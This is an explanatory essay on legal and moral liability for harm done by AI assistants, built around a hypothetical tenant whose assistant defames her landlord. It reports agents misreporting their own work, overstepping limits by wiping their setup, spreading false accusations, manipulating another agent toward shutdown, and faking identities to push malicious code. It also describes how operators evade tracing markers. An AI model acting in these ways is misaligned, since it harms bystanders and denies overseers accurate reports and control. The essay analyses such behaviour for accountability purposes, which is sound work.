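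Ferguson is right that calling an agent "rogue" should not excuse its maker. But he assumes that somebody gave the tool an instruction, and in Dana's case it isn't clear that anyone did. PocketOS is also a counterexample, because its agent broke the rules it had been given. An FTC case would pay the landlord's losses only if the agency obtained money for victims, and he cannot sue under the FTC's statute himself.

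Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to define more precisely who pays when AI causes harm. According to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it would apply product liability to AI systems and let individuals sue developers for defective designs, missing warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous products. Claimants could use circumstantial evidence of a defect. A company that deploys another firm's AI would be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the company could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*.

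The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, deals with hacking by AI agents. According to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. Whoever runs an agent would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage by hacking. The bill would address the problem of intent under the current hacking statute, which Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes as too narrow when no human asked for the intrusion. It would also make a serious change by exposing developers to criminal conviction for something close to negligence.

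Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help the landlord most. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. None of these proposals was law in October 2026.

### Would strict liability drive useful products away?

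Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged a Senate subcommittee to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Several Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Ryan Calo, also a law professor, told Axios that under current law, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts consider AI socially useful, so claimants would have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

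In the invented figures for Dana, her assistant still caused strangers an expected loss of $100 a year with sensible approvals turned on. If strict liability made its maker pay for all such losses, the maker might raise the subscription by a little over $8 a month. Some customers would cancel, but if an assistant is worth only $60 a year more to its user than she pays, and it costs strangers $100, people as a whole are better off without it. Strict liability would also give the maker a reason to look for precautions that no court would think to demand.

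The objection is stronger when users are not the only people who benefit, because the higher price may drive products off the market that do more good than harm. It is also stronger if customers can switch to free software whose developers cannot pay damages, because strangers would then face the same danger with nobody to compensate them. These are reasons to design the rule carefully, but not to assume that every extra cost to a developer is a loss to society. The Future of Life Institute's separate strict-liability proposal avoids much of the problem by covering only catastrophic harm, so it would not help Dana's landlord.

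### The company behind Dana's assistant

Suppose Dana subscribed to a ready-made assistant and kept its default settings, which let it post and log in without asking. The landlord would have a good argument that the design was defective, because an inexpensive approval step would probably have prevented both acts. He could also show that the seller should have expected people to vent. In California, the seller could not defend itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously.

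He would still struggle to recover the whole $20,000. American product liability mainly compensates for injury and property damage, and his $12,000 in lost bookings is neither. A negligence claim for that money would meet the same obstacle as his claim against Dana. His claim for the remaining $8,000, over the accusations, is more promising, just as it was against Dana. He would have to persuade a court that the seller was responsible for publishing them and had carelessly let its product do so. If the assistant had instead damaged his property, for example by bursting his pipes, he could bring an ordinary product claim against the seller, which can probably afford to pay.

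Suppose the seller had required approval for every public post, and Dana turned this requirement off after reading a clear warning. The seller would have a much stronger case, although the landlord could ask why it let her remove a safeguard meant to protect other people. A manufacturer should be more cautious about letting users turn off a safeguard that protects others, such as a car's brakes, than one that mainly protects the user, such as a seat belt.

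If Dana had installed OpenClaw at home, there would be no seller. The model's developer would argue that she chose the permissions, and the volunteers behind OpenClaw would be hard to find or unable to pay. Their licence would not bar the landlord's claim, but he might have nobody to pursue except Dana, his tenant, whose deposit he still holds.

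## Who answers when another AI persuaded the assistant?

In the second version of Dana's story, she says nothing, and a rival landlord's AI persuades her assistant to cause the harm. The injured landlord now has another person to blame, and so do Dana and the company behind her assistant. How much this helps them depends partly on how easily one AI can lead another into doing harm.

### What strangers got other people's assistants to do

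Shapira and colleagues' two-week trial of OpenClaw assistants produced some of the most detailed evidence. Each of the six agents had an owner, but strangers and other agents could also write to it.

One researcher told an agent called Ash a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. She was not Ash's owner, and Ash had no tool for deleting emails. With her approval, Ash wiped its whole email setup instead and reported that the secret was gone. But the email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the software.

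Another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules for running the chat server and later slipped harmful ones into it. Ash removed people from the server and sent another agent a manipulative email meant to make it shut down. Shapira and colleagues describe the email as an attempt and do not report that the agent shut down. Ash also passed the rules to a third agent without being asked, which shows how persuasion by a person can turn into persuasion by an AI.

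After the two weeks, a researcher posing as Ash's owner made a false accusation against a named man and told Ash to spread it. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts, and within minutes several people were asking about it. Ash also tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but failed because the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason.

In the clearest example of one agent changing another's behaviour, the second agent became more careful. A researcher asked Doug and Mira, two agents with the same owner, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When the agents later exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned that the request looked like an attempt to manipulate them, and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests from the researcher.

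Agreement between agents can also be weak evidence. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both rightly dismissed the email, and each treated the other's judgment as support. But they had checked the story by asking the account that the email said was compromised. Similarly, if two of Dana's assistants had agreed that the landlord was a thief, the accusation would not have been much more likely to be true.

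People started all the harmful episodes in the trial, so it shows that an AI can pass on a harmful idea but is weak evidence that AIs come up with such ideas themselves.

### When one AI has orders to influence another

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared simulations in which they told one AI to influence another with simulations in which they didn't. They distinguished persuasion, which relies on arguments and framing, from deception, which relies on false information, and coercion, which relies on threats.

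In the simulation closest to Dana's case, two personal assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. An assistant told to persuade won its user's preferred slot in 36.3% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it was only supposed to negotiate fairly. But persuasion hardly improved its average score, because more negotiations ended without a meeting. Deception raised that score by nearly 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

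In other simulations, an AI reviewed another AI's requests, which it had good reason to reject. It approved more of them when the requesting AI tried to influence it, and deception was again the most effective method. Agents told to persuade honestly still sometimes made false claims.

These results suggest what a rival could achieve by instructing an AI to manipulate others. They are weak evidence of how often an AI would do so unprompted. Persuading an assistant to move a meeting is also much easier to excuse than persuading it to defame somebody. One agent did turn to manipulation on its own. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's account of a test in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Without instructions to deceive anyone, it created fake online identities and used them to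 press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer was human, so this was not a case of one AI persuading another.

### Does the assistant's choice break the chain?

The rival might argue that he only sent messages, and that the choice by Dana's assistant to act on them was an intervening act that broke the chain of causation.

English judges considered a chain of this kind in *Scott v Shepherd* (1773). Shepherd threw a lit firework into a covered market. It landed by a stall, and a man threw it away to protect himself and the goods. It landed by a second stall, whose owner did the same, and it exploded in Scott's face and blinded him in one eye. The court held Shepherd liable because the men in between had only reacted to the danger he created.

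A persuaded assistant has more alternatives than a man holding a lit firework. *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) is a closer comparison because the defendant influenced other people's actions. A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to catch up with a disc jockey driving around the area. Two teenagers raced after him, forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The station blamed the teenagers, but California's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against it because the contest was dangerous precisely in that it could lead excited listeners to drive recklessly.

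If the rival wanted the accusations posted, the same reasoning defeats his argument, because he cannot complain that Dana's assistant did what he had set out to make it do. If he was only careless, the answer depends on whether it was foreseeable that another person's assistant would go along with his AI.

The rival would say that California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI doesn't apply to him, because Dana's assistant caused the harm and he never developed, modified or used it. The landlord would answer that the rival's own AI also caused the harm, by persuading the assistant. The landlord's reading seems better.

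Dana and the seller of her assistant could also argue that an intervening act caused the harm. A stranger's deliberate wrongdoing often breaks the causal chain from someone else's carelessness, but generally not when the careless person left out a precaution meant to prevent that kind of wrongdoing. A locksmith who leaves a door unlocked cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar. The same reasoning applies to the seller if it left out an approval step, because one purpose of that step is to stop outsiders from taking control of the assistant. Dana has a somewhat better argument, since a tenant is less likely than a software company to know that another AI might try to manipulate her assistant.

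### Assisting, encouraging and inducing a wrong

A person can be liable for helping with a wrong that somebody else commits. The usual American rule is section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which Yao treats as the main legal basis for analysing harm that people and AIs cause together. It covers three kinds of defendant:

- someone who acts with the wrongdoer under a common plan;
- someone who knows that another person's conduct is a breach of duty and gives substantial assistance or encouragement;
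- someone who gives substantial assistance towards a wrongful result while also breaching a duty of their own to the victim.

The rule can apply to people who had no direct part in the harm. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a federal appeals court held Linda Hamilton liable for a killing her partner committed during a burglary. She was not there and had not planned the killing, but she had knowingly assisted his criminal business by keeping the accounts and typing the letters for his trade in stolen goods.

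The rival encouraged the accusations in the ordinary sense of the word, but section 876 applies to harm from another person's wrongful conduct. Dana's assistant is not a person and cannot commit a tort. If Dana was careful, nobody on her side did anything wrong, so the rival did not encourage any wrongful conduct.

Rules on inducement have the same gap. In *Lumley v Gye* (1853), a theatre manager persuaded the opera singer Johanna Wagner to break her contract with another theatre, and the court allowed the other theatre to sue him. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), which Gabison and Xian cite as a rare example of platform liability, the US Supreme Court held that a company could be liable for distributing file-sharing software with the aim of promoting copyright infringement. In both cases, the defendant influenced people who could decide to break a contract or a law. Inducing someone means giving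 them a reason to do wrong, and courts have no settled way to apply that idea to a program.

The landlord can avoid this gap by suing the rival directly. He would argue that the rival used two machines to defame him and interfere with his bookings, and that it doesn't matter who owned the second machine. Prosecutors can make a similar argument under the innocent-agent doctrine.

Section 876 is still useful when there is a person behind each AI. If Dana's assistant tells her that another AI is urging it to post a false accusation, and she replies "Go ahead", she and the rival can each be liable for it. If two rival landlords jointly planned the campaign, each is liable for what the other's AI did to carry it out.

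The company that supplied the rival's AI has a strong defence. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued several social media companies whose services the group had used. The Supreme Court relied heavily on *Halberstam* but decided unanimously for the companies, because merely supplying a service to the general public did not amount to knowing and substantial assistance with the attack. A model developer with millions of customers would make the same argument. The argument would be weaker if the developer had ignored specific reports about the rival, or had advertised its product as a way to manipulate other people's assistants.

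English law is narrower than section 876. In *Fish & Fish v Sea Shepherd UK* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a helper is liable only if they shared a common design with the wrongdoer and gave more than trivial assistance.

### When the rival meant it to happen

If the rival told his AI to get the accusations posted and the bookings cancelled, he should bear most of the blame and most of the cost. He is no less responsible for using someone else's assistant than if he had posted the accusations himself. He is also the best defendant for the lost bookings, because the restriction on negligence claims for purely financial loss does not generally protect someone who interfered with the landlord's contracts on purpose. The landlord can therefore claim the whole $20,000 from him, including the $12,000 for the bookings, and perhaps punitive damages.

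Dana gave no instruction, so she can be liable only for her own carelessness, such as leaving the old login in place. The assistant's makers are more at fault than she is for its vulnerability to a stranger. An assistant that obeyed the rival's AI would also have broken OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules on messages from other AIs.

How the rival's AI persuaded Dana's assistant would also matter. If it sent a convincing forged message in which the landlord agreed to the cancellations, a careful human assistant might have believed it too, so the design of Dana's assistant looks less defective. But if the rival's AI simply argued that the landlord deserved to lose his bookings, no careful assistant would have agreed, and the seller would find the design much harder to defend.

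### When the rival was careless

Now suppose the rival told his AI to fill his flats using "whatever works" and left it running. The AI found that his competitor's tenants were unhappy and began persuading their assistants to attack the competitor. The rival wanted customers and never thought about accusations.

This resembles *Weirum* because he created a strong incentive and did nothing to control how his AI pursued it. He was running a business, so a court would expect more care from him than from Dana. Telling the AI to stay honest might not have been enough, since Smith and colleagues found that models sometimes ignored an instruction not to make false claims. A reasonable business would have read some of the AI's messages or blocked it from contacting the competitor's tenants.

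But if the rival didn't intend to interfere, the usual restriction on recovering purely financial loss protects him too. The landlord may then be unable to recover the $12,000 from anyone. To recover the remaining $8,000, for the accusations, the landlord would have to show that the rival carelessly caused someone to publish them. Dana and her seller would also bear a larger share of the fault than if the rival had acted deliberately, since most of it would then have been his.

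### When the AIs drifted into it

In a third scenario, neither Dana nor the rival has set any goal involving the landlord. Both of their AIs take part in an online forum for tenants. The rival's AI mentions that the landlord keeps deposits, and Dana's assistant replies that he kept Dana's. The rival's AI treats this as confirmation and describes a pattern of keeping deposits. A week later, Dana's assistant posts that the landlord is a thief and cites the rival's AI as its source, although much of the story came from the assistant's own first reply.

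In a milder example from the trial by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher told two agents to keep a conversation going, and they answered each other's messages for at least nine days. They went well beyond exchanging messages and began a joint project to design a protocol for coordinating agents. They used about 60,000 tokens of their owners' computing budget but did no other harm.

Dana and the rival had no common plan, because matching text from two programs is not an agreement between their owners. Each could still be negligent for leaving an AI unsupervised on a public forum, particularly after a warning sign. Yao's proposal to make the developer strictly liable for drift is harder to apply to two assistants, because each developer can claim that the other's product drifted first, and a court would need both logs to decide.

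Gabison and Xian describe cascading failures, in which a confused agent makes the agents that depend on it more likely to fail. They suggest that when a group of agents is too complex to explain, a court might infer carelessness from the harm itself. Courts could even come to treat such groups as a risky activity and impose strict liability. Either approach would help the landlord, but both are forecasts, and they fit a company that deploys fifty agents as a team better than two strangers whose assistants met on a forum. If both owners and all the makers took reasonable care, the landlord would probably bear the loss himself.

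### When an outsider had tampered with the rival's AI

A former tenant with a grudge might secretly alter the rival's AI so that it persuades other assistants to act against the landlord. She is then liable as though the AI were hers, because she intended the harm. The rival is one of her victims, but he may also have been careless.

American courts have faced a similar problem with stolen cars. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a woman left her car unlocked with the key in it, and a thief drove it into a motorcyclist. California's Supreme Court held that she was not liable. But in *Palma v. U.S. Industrial Fasteners* (1984), the same court let a claim go ahead against a company that had left a truck unlocked overnight with the key inside. It did so because a truck is more dangerous than a car and harder for a thief to drive safely, and because the company had left it where it might have expected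 trouble.

An AI that reads messages from anyone and can contact thousands of people is more like the truck. The rival's position would be weak if he had given the AI broad powers, ignored a security warning and not checked on it for months, but much stronger if the outsider had exploited a flaw that only the maker could have fixed.

The maker cannot promise that its AI is impossible to hijack, but it can limit what a hijacked AI can do, for example by capping the number of strangers it may contact in a day. Dana's responsibility hardly changes, because her assistant received the same messages whether the rival, his AI or an intruder was behind them, and she should have taken the same precautions in each case.

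### Should the receiving side answer for what it accepts?

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, places responsibility mainly on the side that accepts a message. The argument rests on Promise Theory, a way of modelling systems whose parts make their own decisions. The theory's basic rule is that no agent, human or artificial, can promise anything on behalf of another. Someone who throws a ball cannot ensure a catch, because the catcher decides whether to catch it. The last recipient in a chain of offers and acceptances therefore has the final choice, which Burgess calls the Downstream Principle.

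Burgess applies the principle to each component of an AI assistant. The language model is responsible for responding to a prompt, and the agent software for acting on the model's reply, since neither has to do so. The agent's owner has "ultimate responsibility" for the agent. In Dana's case, this suggests that her side is responsible, because her assistant could have ignored the rival's AI.

A good practical argument for this is that Dana and the seller control what her assistant may do, and an approval step would have protected the landlord from every persuader, including anonymous ones and those in other countries. A rule that focused on the sender would leave many victims with nobody to sue.

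But the comparison with a catcher leaves out the landlord, who was a bystander. That Dana's assistant could have refused doesn't excuse the rival who sent it the message. The comparison also exaggerates the assistant's ability to refuse, because a language model cannot reliably distinguish orders from information. And if only the receiving side had to pay, the rival would have little reason to stop. His AI could write to 10,000 assistants at almost no cost. If each assistant's user spent $11 of her time a year on approvals, protection would cost $110,000 a year, while he could prevent the harm for nothing by not sending the messages.

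Burgess leaves some room for this objection, saying that "the balance of blame might be shifted" if people ran their agents under negligent policies for making or accepting offers. A deliberate plan to cause harm should surely shift it further than negligence. The principle is a sensible guide to who should take precautions, but a much less convincing reason to excuse an instigator. In law, both sides can be liable to the landlord for the same loss.

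### Dividing the $20,000

Suppose the rival acted deliberately, and a jury assigns him 80% of the fault, the seller of Dana's assistant 15%, and Dana 5%. Their shares of the $20,000 are $16,000, $3,000 and $1,000. Suppose also that nobody can find the rival because he used a false name. Some states let a jury assign fault to a person who is not in court, even an unidentified one.

For now, assume that the seller and Dana can be liable for the whole loss. The table shows three rules that American states use.

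| Rule | Landlord collects | Seller finally pays | Dana finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability: each pays only its own share | $4,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Joint and several liability: he may collect everything from either | $20,000 | $19,000 | $1,000 |
| Reallocation: those present split the missing share in proportion to their own | $20,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |

In the second row, the landlord collects everything from the seller, which then recovers $1,000 from Dana. If he collected it all from Dana instead, she could recover only $3,000 from the seller and would end up paying $17,000 despite bearing only 5% of the fault. In practice he would choose the seller, since Dana probably cannot pay.

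Each rule is unfair to somebody. Several liability leaves the landlord, the only innocent party, to bear the rival's $16,000, while joint and several liability makes a company pay more than six times its share. Gabison and Xian expect courts to favour joint and several liability when they cannot separate the causes of a harm, which is likely if several AIs contributed to it. That rule saves the landlord from proving who contributed what and leaves the defendants to argue about it among themselves.

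In California, each defendant can be made to pay all of a claimant's economic losses, such as lost income, but only its own share of the damages for harms such as distress. England generally makes everyone who is responsible for the same damage liable for all of it. Under the American Law Institute's restatement on apportionment, published in 2000, a defendant who carelessly failed to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong must also pay the deliberate wrongdoer's share. This rule could apply to a seller whose assistant lacked any defence against manipulation, even in a state that otherwise limits each defendant to its own share.

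But the table's assumption favors the landlord. A court would probably not make the seller or Dana pay for the lost bookings, so only the rival would owe that $12,000, and the landlord could not collect it unless somebody found him. The three rules would then apply only to the $8,000 caused by the accusations. With the same shares, the landlord would collect $1,600 under several liability and the full $8,000 under either of the other two rules.

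### Finding the person behind an AI

The landlord therefore has a strong reason to identify the rival. American courts let a claimant sue an unknown "John Doe" and then demand records from companies that may know who he is, usually after showing that the claim has some merit. English courts can order an innocent company that became mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing to disclose similar information, through an order named after *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise* (1974). But the landlord has to know which company to ask, and the persuading AI's messages may show an email address but not which model wrote them.

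*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is difficult to trace a harmful agent to the account responsible. A victim can see what the agent did but not which account was paying for it. The company that hosts the model logs every request and the account that made it, but cannot tell which customer's session caused the harm. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing where it came from. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own test. The origin became clear only when the two investigations were linked.

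The proposed solution is to put a distinctive marker in something the agent will read. For example, an investigator might send the agent a message containing an unusual reference code and note the time. The model company would then search its logs from around that time for the code and identify the matching account. To limit abuse, only an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, could request a search, so the landlord would have to persuade one to act for him.

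The researchers recovered every reference code they placed in simulated conversations. Codes stop working if an operator rewrites incoming messages, so the researchers also tested markers based on a combination of features, such as topic and tone. When no one tried to evade it, this method found 96.4% of the marked conversations but also wrongly matched 1.5% of the unmarked ones.

Even a small error rate matters when there are many conversations to search. If 1,000 other conversations were active at the time, the search would produce about 15 false matches along with the right one. Any particular match would then have only about a 6% chance of being the rival's:

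0.964 ÷ (0.964 + 15) ≈ 0.06

A stricter version of the test wrongly matched only 0.20% of unmarked conversations, but missed about a fifth of the marked ones. A match is a lead for an investigator to check and does not prove who was responsible.

When operators knew which features to look for and rewrote their messages to evade the search, detection in conversations fell from 96.4% to 19.2%. The rewriting also removed some of the names and numbers in the messages, which could make an agent less useful for its task. The search does not work if the operator runs the model on his own computer, because no outside company has a log. It is therefore most useful against careless operators, who have no reason to hide.

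Dana's records could help even if the rival's AI has stopped responding. Chocron and colleagues note that any sufficiently long passage can serve as a marker if it is unique among the conversations searched. If Dana's assistant answered the rival's AI, her log contains the exact words and the time, and the same words may still be in the log of the company that hosts his model. The landlord would need to find someone authorised to request that company's records before it deletes them.

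A successful search identifies an account, which may not belong to the person who caused the harm. When the researcher slipped harmful rules into Ash's instructions, the model company's records would have led to Ash's owner, who had not written those rules. Similarly, if a former tenant had tampered with the rival's AI, the search would lead to the rival, and the landlord would need the rival's logs to find the tenant.

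## Does speaking in anger, or leaving the act to a machine, lessen moral blame?

At Christmas 1170, Henry II learned at his castle at Bures in Normandy that Thomas Becket had excommunicated several bishops who supported the crown. Nobody knows exactly what he said next. The famous question, "Will no one rid me of this turbulent priest?", goes back only to a chronicle that the bookseller Robert Dodsley published in 1740. Edward Grim, a monk who wrote a life of Becket in the 1170s, wrote that the king raged at the "miserable drones and traitors" in his household who let a low-born clerk treat their lord with contempt. Grim was in Canterbury, where he saw Becket's murder, so he must have got the king's words from somebody else.

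The two versions put different pressure on the listeners. Henry asks for a volunteer in Dodsley's version, while in Grim's he makes no request but accuses his own men of disloyalty, and the knights may have feared that doing nothing would look like treason. They apparently set out to make Becket lift the excommunications or to bring him back to Normandy by force, but he resisted and they killed him.

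Even at the time, nobody believed Henry had directly ordered the killing. He still did public penance at Avranches in May 1172, where he swore he had not wanted Becket dead. In July 1174 he did penance again at Canterbury and let the monks whip him.

### What Henry could be blamed for

If Henry wanted Becket hurt and hoped somebody would take the hint, he was about as much to blame as if he had given an order. If he felt the wish but never meant anyone to act on it, he was guilty only of the kind of ugly thought most people have had.

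He could also deserve blame for carelessness. He was shouting in front of armed men who depended on his favour, and a king should know what such men will do to please him. His anger is a partial excuse, because it made his words harder to control and a poor guide to what he wanted when calm. Homicide law similarly reduces some provoked killings from murder to manslaughter. But a man who knows he has a temper can take precautions while calm, as someone who plans to drink can leave the car at home.

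Henry's conduct after the murder is a separate matter from his outburst. He gained little from the killing, which made Becket a saint and forced the king to make concessions to the Church. If he had rewarded the knights, that would have been a new wrong, but it would not have turned a careless outburst into a murder plot.

Dana's wish was milder than Henry's, since "pay" may have meant only returning her deposit. If she reads the false accusations the next morning and leaves them up because she enjoys them, she deserves blame for each extra day they stay online, but that doesn't make her to blame for the first post.

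### When the listener is a machine

Dana may well have thought her assistant was harmless, whereas Henry could hardly have thought that of a room full of knights. People often swear at machines without expecting anything to happen, and if an assistant has answered a hundred complaints with sympathy, its user has little reason to expect it to act on the next one. How careless Dana was therefore depends heavily on what she knew. If she knew it had already cancelled her former flatmate's gym membership after a similar complaint, she was reckless, and her anger would excuse her much less.

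The knights also knew what murder was and could have refused, so most of the blame for Becket's death is theirs. An AI assistant, on the usual view, cannot deserve blame. The blame a person in its place would deserve does not automatically pass to Dana, because blame is not a fixed amount that somebody has to carry. A clumsy guest who knocks a heavy flowerpot off a window ledge may deserve some blame, but the person who left it there is equally careless, and no more to blame, if the wind knocks it off instead.

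### Vague instructions make it easier to cheat

Some people give vague instructions on purpose. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat for them without explicitly telling it to. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for each point reported, so they could profit by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways. A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate and found almost the same results.

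| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Turning a dial towards profit is more ambiguous than telling a machine to report a six for every roll, so some of the people at the bottom of the table may not have thought they were cheating. Köbis and colleagues worry about this too, arguing that a vague goal lets people benefit from dishonesty without having to see themselves as dishonest.

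Dana used ordinary language rather than a dial. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, and they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people. In a further study about declaring income for tax, participants intended slightly more cheating when a machine would do it. These participants also had a financial reason to cheat, whereas Dana stood to gain nothing from false accusations. The experiments therefore give no reason to assume that she was hinting, but they suggest that vague wording alone should not be an excuse. If she chose her words so that she could get revenge without ordering it, she is as much to blame as if she had ordered it.

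A human go-between is also a better safeguard than an AI model. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. They cheated less often when the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so these rates may not hold for current assistants.

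### People are lenient about harm done through others

Observers may also judge a person too kindly when somebody else does the harm. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, asked people about a drug company that sold a cancer medicine for $3 a pill. One group read that the company raised the price to $9. Another read that it sold the rights to a smaller firm, which raised the price to $15. The first group rated the company's behaviour 6.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 was very unethical. The second group rated it 5.05, although the sale cost patients more. People who saw both versions thought the sale was worse.

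One defence of this leniency is that a company selling a drug may not know what the buyer will do with it. In a second experiment, with 518 people, the drug ended up at $9 whether the company raised the price itself or sold the drug to a smaller firm that did. Raising the price directly scored 7.45 and selling the drug scored 5.85. The score for selling was 6.35 when the description said the company knew about the coming increase, and 6.62 when the smaller firm was carrying out a contract. People were still somewhat more lenient than they were about direct action, even when the company knew about the increase or controlled it through a contract.

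A smaller group of 43 people, who compared all the versions directly, no longer made any allowance for a company that had knowledge or control, but still judged it less harshly when its knowledge was unclear. That seems the right way to judge Dana. If she knew what her assistant would do and wanted it done, she deserves the same blame as if she had typed the accusations herself. If she didn't know, the machine's role is a reason for leniency, because it is why she didn't know.

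The rival landlord in the second version gets no such allowance if he deliberately had his AI persuade Dana's assistant. He may look less guilty than he is because he acted through two machines. Paharia and colleagues found that suggesting a dubious motive for acting indirectly made people judge the company more harshly. Anyone judging the rival should likewise ask why he didn't post the accusations under his own name.

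### A person makes a better scapegoat than a die

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame by letting players punish each other with real money. Each group of four had 20 points to share. The first player could split them equally, or keep 9, give the second player 9, and leave the other two with 1 each. The first player could also let the second player decide. One of the two who stood to lose could then spend a point to take away up to 7 points from the others.

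First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated the choice and the second player chose the unfair split, first players lost only 1.31 points, while second players lost 3.96. Many first players seemed to expect this, since 56% delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it wasn't.

In a separate version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die that had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. First players lost 2.98 points when the die chose the unfair split, compared with 4.64 when they chose it themselves. They could shift some blame to a die, but much less than to a person. Oexl (2013) found that people could shift blame even to an intermediary who had only unfair options, though an intermediary who only started a random draw received no extra punishment.

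An AI assistant is somewhere between the second player and the die. Its position matters under the measure that Bartling and Fischbacher propose, which divides responsibility according to how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome and gives chance no share. Suppose Dana was sold an assistant that sometimes acts on complaints. With invented numbers, the sale created a 0.1% chance of an attack on her landlord that evening, and her remark raised the chance to 1%. The assistant then attacked him.

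| | If the assistant counts as a person who chose | If the assistant counts as a die |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | 0.1% | 10% |
| Dana | 0.9% | 90% |
| Assistant | 99% | nothing |

Neither column assigns Dana a fair share of the blame. Under the first, the humans can shift nearly all the blame to a machine that cannot bear it. The second makes her almost wholly responsible for grumbling, because the measure counts how much she changed the odds and ignores whether she could have known she was changing them. The players in the experiment all knew the rules and the die's odds, whereas Dana had no such knowledge. The measure predicted punishment better than alternatives based on outcomes or intentions, but it treats someone who delegates to a die as fully responsible, and even those players were more forgiving than that.

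### How people divide blame between users and AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. About fifty people read each version and rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, so the two ratings don't have to add up to 100.

| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
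|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The last row is the closest to Dana's case, because she gave no task. The result counts against her, since the user in that version had not asked for money and still got a rating of nearly 50. Some participants may have thought that anyone who runs such a system should be held responsible for what it does, and others may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

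When the researchers added a developer to the story, participants gave the developer a large causal role and reduced the user's role, but not the AI's. A landlord who hears only about Dana and her assistant may therefore blame her more than a landlord who also hears who designed the assistant.

An AI cannot be a defendant, so a court would have to leave it out when dividing fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who then receives the AI's share of the blame in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* They briefly trained 199 American mock jurors in what counts as legal fault, then asked each to divide the fault in two of four invented cases among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. In one case, someone cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos to fake a kidnapping. About 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI.

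The researchers then told the jurors that an AI cannot bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. That range is too wide to establish how common the shift is, but such a shift could hurt both Dana and her landlord. Jurors who were ready to blame the assistant might decide that Dana should have watched it, or that her landlord should have changed his password, without having learned anything new about either of them.

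Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would help the landlord if jurors moved the AI's share of fault to Dana, who has little money, but it would not restore the damages he lost if they moved that share to him.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Perhaps nobody deserves the blame that people want to give the assistant. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn would make such cases more common. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives.

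The instructions for an ordinary product determine who has control of it. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour during use, so no one can write a manual describing in advance what it will do. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop and the parents did not ask for it. He concludes that neither has enough control to be fairly blamed, and that society is unlikely to give up such machines.

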